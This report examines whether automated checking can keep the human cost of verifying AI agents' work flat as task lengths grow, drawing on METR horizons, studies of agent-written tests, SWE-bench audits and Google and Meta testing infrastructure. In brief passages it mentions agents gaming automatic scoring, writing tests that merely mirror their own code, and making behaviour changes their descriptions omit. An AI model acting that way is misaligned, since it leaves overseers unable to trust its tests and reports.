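# Whether automated checking tools can keep verification cost flat as AI tasks lengthen

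## What flat verification cost means

Verification is the work of deciding whether a finished result is acceptable. It has become a distinct problem in AI because people now delegate long pieces of work to AI systems. A programmer describes a change to a program, and an agent (a language model with tools for running commands and editing files) works on it unattended and returns a patch that would have taken a skilled person hours to write. Someone then has to judge the patch. The AI system that produced the work is the *generator*, and a *checker* is any automatic means of judging that work. If checkers can do most of the judging, the human effort that delegation requires might stay roughly level as tasks get longer. Otherwise, people spend much of the time they save on checking the work.

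Task length is commonly measured by the *time horizon*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines it in its periodically updated page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent succeeds with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, and the agent's own running time is typically several times shorter. In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above that length. Horizons have grown quickly, and METR has had to extend its measurements to keep up. In January METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave METR's next update in November.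 According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and it finds models weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding.

These figures are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling times barely changed. The gap between benchmark and workplace looks larger still. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads Mythos Preview's 80% horizon off METR's chart as 4 hours. He compares this with data that Google and OpenAI published on their own internal tasks, which show 80% success at about 9 minutes for Google and about 16 minutes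 for OpenAI, after he adjusted the OpenAI figure upward for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Part of the difference arises because METR measures the horizon on self-contained, well-specified tasks for which someone has already built software to check the result.

Four kinds of checker matter most for software. A test suite runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. A static analyzer examines the code without running it and reports patterns that are likely to be faults. A proof checker checks a formal proof that the program satisfies a mathematical statement of its purpose. An AI reviewer is a language model, or several working together, that reads or runs another system's work and reports faults or a score.

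Each of them depends on a *specification*, a statement of what the work must do that is precise enough to check against. *The Verification Horizon*, a paper from the group that builds the Qwen models (Qwen Team, 2026), argues that any checker is only a proxy for what the person wanted, and that people often cannot say what they wanted until they see a result that violates it.

A checker can go wrong in two directions. Its *detection rate* is the share of real faults that it reports, and a fault that gets past every checker is an *escaped fault*. A report of a fault where there is none is a *false alarm*. (The Qwen paper, like much work on training, uses "false positive" for a bad solution that passes. In the literature on bug-finding tools the same phrase usually means a false alarm.)

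### Where the cost goes

*Verification cost* is everything spent on deciding whether a result is acceptable, plus the expected loss from the faults that get through. For a task of length L, in hours of skilled human time, it has five parts:

$$C(L) = C_{spec} + C_{run} + C_{alarms} + C_{review} + C_{escapes}$$

Writing the specification comes first. A one-hour fix may need two sentences, but a month-long project needs many decisions about behaviour that nobody has yet thought through, and those decisions can conflict. The effort could therefore grow in proportion to L or somewhat faster. It grows more slowly when the work extends an existing system, because its conventions already cover most of those decisions. Benchmarks don't measure this effort because the people who wrote the task did this work before the agent started.

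Running the checker uses computing and adds delay. How fast its cost grows with task length depends mostly on how often it runs. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) separates the generator's cost from the checker's. If one run costs x for input text and y for output text, making n complete attempts and judging them at the end costs about n(x + y) plus the price of the final judgment. Checking along the way adds a cost that depends on the share of steps checked. Suppose the number of steps is proportional to task length L and the checker runs at every step. The cost of checking then grows with L if each check reads only the new step, but with L² if each check rereads everything so far. At L², a task ten times as long costs a hundred times as much to check. Discounts for text that the model has already processed lower this cost, but it still grows with L².

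Measured overheads vary widely. *Sherlock* (2025) found that a single checker on a single output could multiply the monetary cost by up to 53.2 and the delay by up to 28.9, compared with no checking. The total cost can still be small. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), a setup with one AI critic and one round of review reached 62.7% accuracy at $0.47 per trial, including the agent's run and the revisions prompted by the critic. An engineer who earns $60 an hour makes that much in about half a minute, so computing costs could grow considerably before they rivalled the cost of human work.

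People have to sort the alarms a checker raises. If it raises a fixed number of false alarms per hour of work, the time spent sorting them is proportional to task length, L. As an invented example, two false alarms per hour at five minutes each take 10 minutes on a one-hour task and 160 minutes on a 16-hour one. Making a checker more sensitive usually produces more false alarms, so the extra sorting time can offset the money saved on escaped faults.

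Human review of whatever the checkers leave undecided grows by default with the amount of output. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a company's capacity for review does not increase just because its agents produce more patches. METR's evaluations still need human reviewers even though the tasks come with automatic scoring. A full evaluation is around 1,000 runs, which in theory take about a day. Language models, keyword searches and people then flag runs that may have gamed the scoring, and several human reviewers go through the flagged ones. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, though some of that time goes to broken infrastructure and setting up the model.

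The time horizon does not include the time people spend prompting, waiting and checking. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) observes that converting a horizon into a speed-up requires separate data on this time, which screen recordings could supply.

The last cost is the loss from escaped faults, which is the number of faults that escape times the damage each one does. That number grows with L unless detection improves. The damage per fault may grow too, since later parts of a long task build on earlier ones. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents an economic model that compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying it, and it counts the whole period in which an error goes undetected as part of the cost.

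### Three meanings of "flat"

Flat verification cost could mean a constant number of human hours per task. A manager can easily achieve this by capping review at one hour, but the cap does nothing to maintain quality. If a reviewer needs an hour to read all of a short patch, the same hour covers perhaps a sixteenth of a patch sixteen times as long. Faults in the unread part add to the fifth component of verification cost, and nobody notices them for a while.

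Flat verification cost could also mean that verification stays a constant share of production cost. This definition lets checking time grow with the task. If checking always takes a tenth of the time a person would have needed for the work, a 160-hour task needs 16 hours of checking. The share also depends heavily on what counts as production cost. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a study of machine-written misinformation, found that the cheapest models produced an article for about 0.1 cents, while fact-checking it with an AI agent cost more than 20 cents. If the price of generation halves and the price of checking stays the same, the ratio of checking cost to generation cost doubles. For an employer who used to pay a person for the whole job, the cost of that person is probably the better denominator.

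The third meaning adds to either of the first two the condition that the number of escaped faults per task must not rise. It is the strictest meaning and the one that matters to someone who has to rely on the result, because it rules out keeping verification cost flat by letting more faults through.

### The detection rate that this requires

Let the generator make r faults per hour of work, with the hour again measured in skilled human time. A task of length L then contains rL faults on average. If all the checks together have detection rate d, then (1 − d)rL faults escape. Keeping that number at or below a tolerance of E per task requires

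$$d \geq 1 - \frac{E}{rL}$$

whenever rL is larger than E. Take r = 0.5, one fault for every two hours of work, and E = 0.1, one escaped fault in every ten tasks. Both values are illustrative.

| Task length | Expected faults | Required detection rate | Escaped faults if detection stays at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.5 | 80% | 0.1 |
| 16 hours | 8 | 98.75% | 1.6 |
| 160 hours | 80 | 99.875% | 16 |

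As the required detection rate rises from 80% to 99.875%, the share of faults that checks are allowed to miss falls from one in five to one in 800. Each doubling of task length halves that share. If human hours are also to stay constant, automatic checkers have to supply the entire improvement.

It would also be hard to confirm that a checker misses fewer than one fault in 800. Even catching every one of 2,000 known faults would fall somewhat short of showing this at the usual 95% confidence. METR gives a related reason for not publishing horizons at 99% success. Measuring them would require many more tasks and would be far more sensitive to broken ones.

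For some work, the tolerance can reasonably grow with the task. If a client accepts 0.1 escaped faults per hour of work, the L cancels and 80% detection is enough at every length. *VeriHarness* (2026) notes that a long piece of work contains many claims that can be right or wrong independently, and a reader of a long report may put up with a few small slips. A growing tolerance is much less reasonable for a program in which one fault can corrupt everything downstream, or for any result that people accept or reject as a whole. METR's definition of a long task points towards a fixed tolerance. It excludes bundles of separate problems, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

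The formula assumes that r is constant, but the evidence is unsettled. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per unit of human task time, which implies an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) had reported a wider gap, with 50% horizons four to six times as long as 80% horizons. Ord changed his mind after later curve fits suggested that the failure rate falls as a task goes on.

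Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that such curves cannot establish whether the failure rate changes during a task. Tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, produces the same curve as a falling rate. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. If the rate is constant and runs are independent, two runs of a task both succeed as often as a single run succeeds on a task twice as long. In METR's earlier data on five frontier models, two runs both succeeded as often as a single run on a task less than twice as long, which suggests that the rate rises. In the newer data, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao adds that the result could also arise because human time tracks difficulty only loosely.

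The requirement is not very sensitive to this. Suppose that faults accumulate as L to the power 0.7, within the range of 0.6 to 0.9 that one of those later fits gave for the failures of leading models. With the other numbers unchanged, the required detection rate is 97.1% at 16 hours and 99.4% at 160. The climb is gentler but it is still a climb. (Whole-task failures and individual faults are different things, so the exponent is only a rough guide.)

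Better generators matter more. The formula depends on the product rL, so a generator that makes half as many faults per hour can take on tasks twice as long with the same checker. If any single fault ruins a task and the fault rate is constant, a task at the generator's 50% horizon contains about 0.69 faults on average and requires a detection rate of about 86%, whether that horizon is one hour or a hundred. So someone who only delegates tasks at the horizon might not need better checkers as horizons grow. This is the most hopeful version of the argument for flat cost, but it counts only the faults that METR's automatic scoring detects, and METR reports that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole.

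### False confidence

At the 50% horizon, half of the results are bad before anyone checks them, which affects how likely a result that passes the checker is to be good. *False confidence* means trusting an accepted result more than the checker's verdict justifies. The calculation below again uses illustrative numbers, but it counts whole results instead of single faults.

Suppose a checker always catches 90% of bad results and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. If 20 of every 100 results are bad, it passes 2 bad results and 72 good ones, so 2.7% of what it accepts is bad. On harder tasks, where 50 of every 100 results are bad, it passes 5 bad results and 45 good ones, so 10% of what it accepts is bad. At twice the horizon, assuming a constant failure rate, 75 of every 100 results are bad, and 25% of what it accepts is bad.

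To a team that looks only at rejected results, the checker seems to improve even as its passes become less reliable. In the first case, it rejects 26 results, of which 8 are good, so nearly a third of its rejections are mistakes. In the second, it rejects 50, of which 5 are good, so only a tenth are mistakes. To catch the decline, the team has to check a sample of accepted results, which takes human hours.

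Published accuracy figures need the same care. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) reports an AI checker with a precision of 0.94 (the share of its positive verdicts that were right) and a recall of 0.97 (the share of true positives that it found). These figures are better than the 90% and 10% above, but precision depends on the mix of good and bad work in the test as well as on the checker. Both scores are also for individual criteria, and a long task may have dozens of them.

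## What a passing test suite shows

A software test sets up a situation, runs the code, and compares what happens with what should happen. The part that makes the comparison is called the *test oracle*. In most tests the oracle is an assertion, a line of code that states what must be true and makes the test fail if it isn't.

Take an online shop that gives refunds up to 30 days after delivery. A programmer asks an agent to implement the rule, and the agent writes a function and a test:

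```python
def can_refund(order, today):
    return (today - order.placed).days <= 30

def test_refuses_late_refund():
    order = Order(placed=date(2026, 3, 1), delivered=date(2026, 3, 10))
    assert can_refund(order, today=date(2026, 4, 5)) == False
```

The test sets up an order placed on 1 March and delivered on 10 March, runs the function with 5 April as today's date, and checks that the answer is no. The test passes, but the shop owes this customer a refund. The agent counted the 30 days from the order, but under the rule they run from delivery. 5 April is 35 days after the order but only 26 after delivery.

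More tests from the same agent would probably not help, because the code and the tests rest on the same misreading. A test with a refund request on 20 March would pass under either reading. To expose the fault, someone has to take a case where the two readings give different results and work out the right answer from the rule itself. Testing researchers call the difficulty of working out the right answer the test oracle problem.

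A test can also be wrong because its author copied the expected answer from the code. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which language models often wrote assertions that matched what a program did instead of what it should have done. Such tests are still useful for detecting later changes in behaviour, but they can't show that the original behaviour was right.

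Coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, does not measure any of this. The refund test covers 100% of the function. If the programmer deletes the comparison and leaves only the call, coverage is still 100%, although the test can now fail only if the function crashes. Low coverage is much more informative than high coverage, because tests can't catch a fault in a line they never run. Banik and colleagues cite a study of mature test suites that found gaps of up to 51 percentage points between the share of code the suites executed and the share whose results they checked. Mutation score, the share of small deliberately inserted faults that a suite detects, comes closer to measuring how well the tests check results.

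### The tests that coding agents write

Most evidence about agents' tests comes from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase that maintainers merge or reject. Four of the five studies below draw on AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that agents opened on GitHub, so their samples overlap and many of the agents are more than a year old.

Banik and colleagues looked for assertions in the lines that five agents had added to 86,156 test files from 33,596 pull requests. They called an assertion a strong oracle if it compared a result with a specific value or checked for a particular error, content or type, and a weak oracle if it only checked, for example, that a result existed or was true. In 80.2% of the files, the added lines contained a weak oracle or none at all.

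That figure probably makes the tests look worse than they are. If an agent edits one line in a file full of good assertions, the file still counts as having no oracle. The numbers for newly created files avoid this problem. Among those files, the share with strong oracles ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Anthropic's Claude Code. Codex also contributed 65% of the pull requests, so it strongly influences the overall result. On the other hand, an oracle can be wrong and still count as strong in this study, as the one in the refund test would.

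Agents look considerably better in a comparison with human developers. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 agent-supported pull requests with 95,759 in which the study found no trace of an agent. All were merged between January 2025 and April 2026 in 391 Java projects that had both kinds. Of the new tests in agent-supported pull requests, 6.4% had no assertion of their own, against 10.6% in the human ones. Part of this difference may come from people moving assertions into helper functions, which the study did not count. The result differs from the 80.2% largely because the study looked at whole tests and accepted any assertion, weak or strong. Its data are also newer, with 40% of the agent-supported pull requests dating from the last two months of the study period.

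*Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 204,673 files, 179,732 of them from agents. The researchers parsed Python code without running it and looked for strong assertions, boundary cases such as zero or an empty list, and signs of flakiness. A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code, often because it depends on random numbers, the clock or files on disk.

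| Measure | Agents | Humans | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that change tests, in a typical project | 55.0% | 45.8% | Milanese and colleagues |
| New tests without an assertion of their own | 6.4% | 10.6% | Milanese and colleagues |
| Strong assertions, as a share of those classified | 85.4% | 88.1% | Jhanglani and colleagues |
| Types of boundary case per file | 0.62 | 0.32 | Jhanglani and colleagues |
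| Signs of instability per file | 0.41 | 0.30 | Jhanglani and colleagues |

The agents' advantage on boundary cases is plausible, because listing standard awkward inputs is tedious for people and easy for a language model. Agents used zero as an input in 27.7% of cases, against 11.2% for humans. But the tool that produced these numbers was crude. It did not classify the plain `assert` statements that many Python projects use, and it found recognizable assertions in only about 16% of a random sample of agent files and 7% of human ones. Some of the gap may therefore exist because more agent files contained assertions the tool could recognize. The study also reports that neither group ever tested negative numbers. This is almost certainly an error in the measurement, because Python's parser represents −1 as a minus sign applied to 1, and the tool only looked for single constants. The instability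 figures are counts of suspicious code patterns, and the paper gives no results from rerunning the tests.

### Whether the tests reach the new code

A test can check changed lines only if it runs them. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, examined 4,882 agent pull requests in Java and Python. Of those that changed the program itself, 50.4% changed no tests. For the merged pull requests that they could build and run, the projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. In nearly two-thirds of the Python pull requests, existing tests ran none of the changed lines.

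The researchers measured what the agents' own tests added by removing them and running each suite again. The agents' tests raised average coverage of the changed lines from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python. But coverage rose in only 35.9% of Java pull requests and 22.5% of Python ones. In Java, the lack of improvement is often harmless, because existing tests already covered every changed line in 42.2% of cases. Full coverage explains only about 8% of cases in Python, where agents mostly added tests that ran some other part of the program.

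Error handling was the weakest area. In Python, 81.0% of the lines that agents added inside error-handling blocks were not executed by any test. The Java figure is 86.0%, but it is based on only 43 lines.

The study had no human comparison, so these results don't show that agents cover their changes less well than people do. Milanese and colleagues did compare the two. In the 95 projects where they could measure coverage, they detected no difference in how well tests covered agents' and people's changes to the program. Low coverage seems to be due partly to the projects themselves. Still, a team that approves an agent's change because the suite passes may be relying on tests that never ran the changed code.

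### Tests that pass without the fix

Performance fixes are a good case for asking what a passing test establishes because they have a clear purpose, which is to make a program faster or reduce its memory use without otherwise changing it. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,262 performance problems that agents had tried to fix. Only 11% of the fixes came with a performance test or benchmark. The researchers then reran 30 merged fixes that included test changes and measured the results.

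In 17 of the 28 cases where the accompanying tests could run on the old code, the old code passed them too. Tests of ordinary behaviour should give the same result before and after an optimization, so these passes were no evidence of an improvement. Only 2 of the 30 fixes had tests that failed on the old code for a performance reason. One agent wrote a timing test that required a function to process 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds. The unfixed function took about 41 microseconds, so it could have become 2,000 times slower and still passed.

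When measured, 18 of the 30 fixes delivered an adequate improvement, three fell short of the claimed improvement, and nine gave no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions did not mention, on inputs their tests did not cover. One sped up a table search but made it miss keys inserted in descending order. Qi and colleagues chose fixes that were practical to rerun, which favoured small ones, so these rates may not hold for agents' performance work in general.

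Running new tests on the old code is a safeguard that takes few resources and no human effort. If they all pass on the old code, they can't show whether the change achieved its purpose. Tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new code are better evidence, but the refund test could easily do both while enforcing the wrong rule.

### Errors in carefully built suites

Benchmark builders take far more care over tests than a busy team would. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, takes real problems from open-source projects and scores each solution with tests that the model can't see. Some of these tests fail before the correct fix and pass after it, and others check that the rest of the program still works. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

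The filtered set still had serious errors. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material flaws in the tests or the description for at least 59.4% of them. This rate doesn't carry over to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only problems that models often fail. Still, about 82 of the 500 problems, roughly a sixth, were flawed even though they had been chosen using more than 5,000 individual expert reviews.

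Most of these flaws made the tests reject correct work. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, the tests for one problem from the code-checking tool pylint import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that used another name failed immediately. Another 18.8% of the problems had tests for features that the description left out. One problem from the mathematics library SymPy described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

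OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%).

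This second audit also counted tests that accept wrong work because they check too little of the requested feature. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%. Engineers flagged somewhat more tasks overall, but more than twice as many for this flaw. Agent-assisted review may be weaker at noticing what a test doesn't check, though one comparison isn't enough to settle this.

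When a test rejects correct work, the failure is at least visible, although someone has to investigate it, or an agent may spend time changing sound code to fit the bad test. A fault that a test wrongly accepts can go unnoticed because nobody has a reason to look for it. The audits probably undercount tests that accept wrong work. The Verified audit began with problems that models failed, and tests that are too easy to pass are less likely to turn up there.

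The scores include passes on broken tasks. The best pass rate that OpenAI gives for SWE-bench Pro is 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. The agent-assisted review, which gave the lower count of broken tasks, left 531 sound ones, so at least 56 of those passes were on tasks it judged broken. Incomplete solutions can pass weak tests, and models can also remember answers. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a parameter from the software's release notes that the tests required but the description did not.

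### Which costs fall

AI makes much of the work of testing easy. An agent can write the set-up code, list boundary cases, produce hundreds of tests and run them after every edit, using only some computing time. Some oracles also take almost no effort to obtain. Any program, whatever its purpose, should not crash or hang. Existing tests record the expected results for old behaviour, and for an optimization, the old version of the program can supply the expected output for any input.

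Even then, someone has to interpret the differences. When Qi and colleagues compared old and new versions on generated inputs, the outputs differed for 24 of the 30 fixes. Ten of these differences were intended or harmless, and 14 were unannounced changes in behaviour. Telling them apart required judging what each program was supposed to do.

New features have no old version to compare with, and long tasks often consist largely of new features. Banik and colleagues found strong oracles in only 18.2% of test files from feature work, against 25.6% for bug fixes. As an invented example, suppose that each hour of skilled work adds three behaviours that could be interpreted in two ways, and that a person needs two minutes to settle each one. That person would spend 6 minutes on a one-hour task, 96 minutes on a 16-hour task, and 16 hours on a 160-hour task. Even if writing and running the tests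 takes no time, the person's time stays flat only as a share of the work. Better models would misread fewer requirements, and an agent could save time by asking only about the ones it doubts, though the agent in the refund example had no doubts.

Expected answers also go out of date. Milanese and colleagues found that agent-supported pull requests add tests more often than human ones and modify or delete them less often, which suggests that suites will grow and keep more old answers. They also cite a benchmark study in which coding agents could repair failing tests, but did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the updated behaviour. If the shop extends its refund period to 60 days, a test that requires a refusal on day 35 will fail and the agent will correct it. But a test that requires a refund on day 10 will still pass, so no failure will prompt the agent to check day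 45.

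## How Google, Meta and Microsoft check every code change

Test suites cost more to run as they grow. Google, Meta and Microsoft faced this problem long before coding agents existed, and their experience is the longest record of automatic checking under rapid growth. All three use continuous integration, in which an automatic system builds and tests changes as engineers merge them into shared code.

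If engineers make N changes a day and the system runs all M tests on each one, that takes N × M test runs a day. Doubling both the changes and the tests quadruples the number of runs. Google once tried to test every change separately. *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Gao and colleagues, 2017) reports that changes and tests were each growing roughly linearly, so the demand for computing grew quadratically.

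The data cover about a month in early 2016, when over 500,000 changes affected 5.5 million test targets. A test target is one or more test cases that Google's system runs as a unit. Running every target on every change would have taken about 2.75 trillion runs. Google recorded a little over 4 billion outcomes, or roughly one for every 700 possible runs.

### Running fewer tests

Google's first remedy was dependency analysis, which skips tests that a change can't affect. Gupta, Ivey and Penix explained the method in a 2011 blog post. Code at Google declares which other code it needs, and these declarations form a graph. The system follows the graph from the changed files to every test that depends on them, directly or indirectly. In their example, a change to a YouTube component affects one test target, while a change to a common library affects tests for two products.

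Dependency analysis misses no failures if all dependencies are declared, but it saves little when a change touches code that everything uses. Google launched its Test Automation Platform (TAP) in 2009, assuming that dependency analysis would be enough to control demand. By 2012 the company was running short of machines, according to Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues (2025) in *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction*.

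Google then began to batch changes. TAP collects consecutive merged changes and tests the code after the last one. In an example from Memon and colleagues, five of 16 changes affect the same test, which runs once instead of five times. If the number of batches per day is fixed, the number of runs grows only with the number of tests, so quadratic growth becomes linear. But batching delays results, and engineers can no longer tell from a failure alone which change caused it. At busy times Google started a batch every 45 minutes, but the researchers saw delays of up to nine hours.

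Today TAP starts a full round of tests only when the previous round has freed enough machines. This limits computing cost, but extra demand makes tests wait longer. After someone breaks a test, it takes one to two hours to start failing, and the person responsible can wait four hours or more to find out. Kondareddy and colleagues report that, left unchecked, demand grows by a double-digit percentage each year. Even at 10%, it would double in a little over seven years.

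Most test runs don't reveal anything new. In the 2016 data, 91% of test targets passed at least once and never failed. Memon and colleagues report that 63,000 targets failed at least once, although their detailed breakdown implies somewhat more. After they removed flaky targets, only 1.23% had exposed a new breakage or a fix. Targets more than ten dependency steps from the changed code rarely broke.

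Patterns like these make it possible to predict which tests to run first. Google's predictor uses data such as the size of a change, its number of reviewers and each target's recent history, but not the change's content. About every 20 minutes, it selects the targets most likely to have broken. In an evaluation on three months of data, running the top 25% of targets caught 85% of the changes that broke something. A random 25% still caught 56%, because many bad changes break several targets and one failure is enough to expose them. The median time to detect a breakage fell from 107 minutes to 37. Google also runs full rounds of tests, which later catch breakages that the predictor missed.

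Meta, then called Facebook, trained a predictor on its own past test results. According to *Predictive Test Selection* (2018), the company halved its testing costs by running fewer than a third of the tests that each change might affect. It still caught over 95% of individual test failures and over 99.9% of faulty changes.

Microsoft has built a similar system. *Data-driven test selection at scale*, by Bhagwan, Guptha and colleagues, describes a statistical model that works across hundreds of codebases and catches more than 99% of buggy pull requests.

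These are the companies' own figures, and an independent comparison was less favourable to prediction. *Contrasting Test Selection, Prioritization, and Batch Testing at Scale* (Fallahzadeh, Rigby and Adams, 2024) ran simulations on test results from Chrome, another Google project and an open-source Java project. Selecting tests by their failure history cut the median wait for results by up to 96% but missed up to 55% of failures. Testing changes in batches cut the wait by up to 99% and missed none. The study did not test the companies' own predictors, so its results don't contradict their figures, but they suggest that the predictor's quality matters a great deal. Prediction has still spread, which *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (2026) attributes to the weakness of dependency graphs and coverage data in large systems that mix programming languages and run on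 many machines.

### Finding the change at fault

When a batch fails, the standard way to find the cause is bisection. The system tests the version halfway through the batch, keeps the half in which the failure first appears, and repeats until one change is left. This takes six runs for 64 changes and seven for 128, so doubling the batch adds only one run. The search takes longer if several changes are at fault.

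Flaky tests interfere with bisection because one false result sends the search into the wrong half. Google's software therefore repeats runs and accounts for how flaky each test has been in the past. It automatically reverts a change only if the change appears to have broken at least ten targets. Only about a quarter of breaking changes meet that condition, and nearly half break a single target.

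Google's engineers checked more than 250 of the software's conclusions by hand and found five wrong, an accuracy of 98%. A second program, which double-checks conclusions through extensive reruns, had wrongly confirmed two of those five. Kondareddy and colleagues estimate that the second program is 99.2% accurate, but they would need at least 5,000 manual checks to measure this properly.

In the 2016 data, 41% of the 115,160 test targets that had both passed and failed were flaky. A false failure also becomes more likely as a test suite grows. Suppose, for illustration, that each test fails for no good reason once in 10,000 runs. A suite of 1,000 tests then has about a 10% chance of at least one false failure per run, and a suite of 10,000 has a 63% chance.

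Rerunning failed tests removes most false failures and takes little computing, but it can hide real faults that appear only sometimes, such as those that depend on timing. Some false failures also persist after reruns. Kondareddy and colleagues describe a compiler that occasionally produces a bad file without reporting an error. The build system stores the file for reuse, so reruns keep failing until the stored copy expires or the build moves to another data centre.

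People have to deal with whatever remains. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) describes engineers with hundreds of tasks in their backlogs, many generated by automatic monitoring. An engineer could spend hours on an alarm that turned out to be noise and overlook an important one.

### Warnings that people act on

Every warning from a static analyzer also takes up people's time. Google's Tricorder platform runs many analyzers and posts their warnings in the code review tool. Engineers can mark a warning as unhelpful, and the Tricorder team can switch off an analyzer if more than about 10% of its warnings are unhelpful. Even a correct warning counts as unhelpful if engineers see no reason to act on it. This limits the share of unhelpful warnings, but their number can still grow with the amount of code.

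Meta found that the timing of a report matters at least as much as its accuracy. Meta's analyzer, Infer, looks for faults such as crashes and memory errors. At first it ran overnight on the whole codebase of Facebook's Android app, and the team assigned 20 to 30 of the reported issues to developers. The developers fixed almost none, although the team believed fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms. The team then kept the same analysis, with the same false alarm rate, but had Infer comment on changes during code review, and developers fixed over 70% of the reported issues.

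The developers explained that switching to an unrelated problem took effort, and that the overnight reports often reached people who weren't working on that code. During review, developers already had the code in mind. Infer doesn't analyse the entire codebase for each change, and by default it reports only new problems, so old warnings don't reappear in every review.

A coding agent probably has less trouble switching tasks than a person does, so overnight lists might be more useful now than they were in Meta's trial. The agent would still have to recognize false alarms, or it might change correct code to silence them. Similarly, Microsoft's large-scale fuzzing can run around the clock, feeding programs generated inputs to find crashes, but someone has to decide what to do about the crashes it finds.

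### Computing costs with coding agents

AI agents are now adding to the load on these systems. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, started a plan in October 2025 to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026 it had decided it needed thirty times its current scale, according to Neowin's *GitHub pivots to 'Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis*. Claw Times (2026), a secondary source to treat with caution, quotes a GitHub executive as saying that developers and agents were making 275 million commits (saved changes) a week, compared with 1 billion in all of 2025. It also reports that GitHub's service for running builds and tests used 2.1 billion minutes in one week of April 2026, about twice the 2025 level. If both figures are right, computing for builds and tests has grown far more slowly than the number of commits, perhaps because many commits don't trigger tests.

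Large changes strain these systems more than small ones. The trade publication LeadDev describes a study in which agents' failed pull requests tended to be larger and touch more files than successful ones, and failed automatic checks far more often. *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (2025) notes that coverage-based selection still leaves many tests to run when a change affects several files.

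Test runs can also grow quadratically within a single long task. This is an inference from the companies' experience, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose an agent takes ten steps for each hour of skilled human work, adds two tests at each step, and reruns every test after every step. After n steps, it has made n(n + 1) test runs. A one-hour task needs 110 runs, which take 11 seconds at a tenth of a second each.

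For longer tasks, the agent could copy the companies' remedies by running only the 20 most relevant tests after each step and the full suite at ten evenly spaced points.

| Task length | Steps | Every test after every step | 20 tests per step and ten full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 160 | 25,760 runs (43 minutes) | 4,960 runs (8 minutes) |
| 160 hours | 1,600 | 2,561,600 runs (71 hours) | 49,600 runs (83 minutes) |

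With the remedies, a task ten times as long needs ten times as many runs instead of about a hundred times as many. But the agent can go 160 steps between full runs on the longer task, compared with 16 on the shorter one, so it may build a lot of work on an unnoticed mistake. Once a full run fails, bisection needs only about eight runs of the failing test to find the step responsible. If the agent ran the full suite every 16 steps on both tasks, the longer one would take about 5.4 hours of computing, and the quadratic growth would return.

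Even 71 hours on an ordinary cloud machine would probably cost less than an hour of an engineer's time. The delay could matter more than the money, though running tests on several machines at once would shorten it.

### Human costs with coding agents

Controlling computing costs does not keep the amount of human work flat. Google's engineers have rewritten TAP several times, but one team's work serves every change, so the work per change can fall as volume rises. Review and repair are harder to spread across changes. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a 2025 Google survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, in which greater use of AI was associated with faster software delivery but less stability.

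*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of code changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, with AI agents responsible for over 80% of the increase. The changes that people submitted also contained about twice as many lines. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

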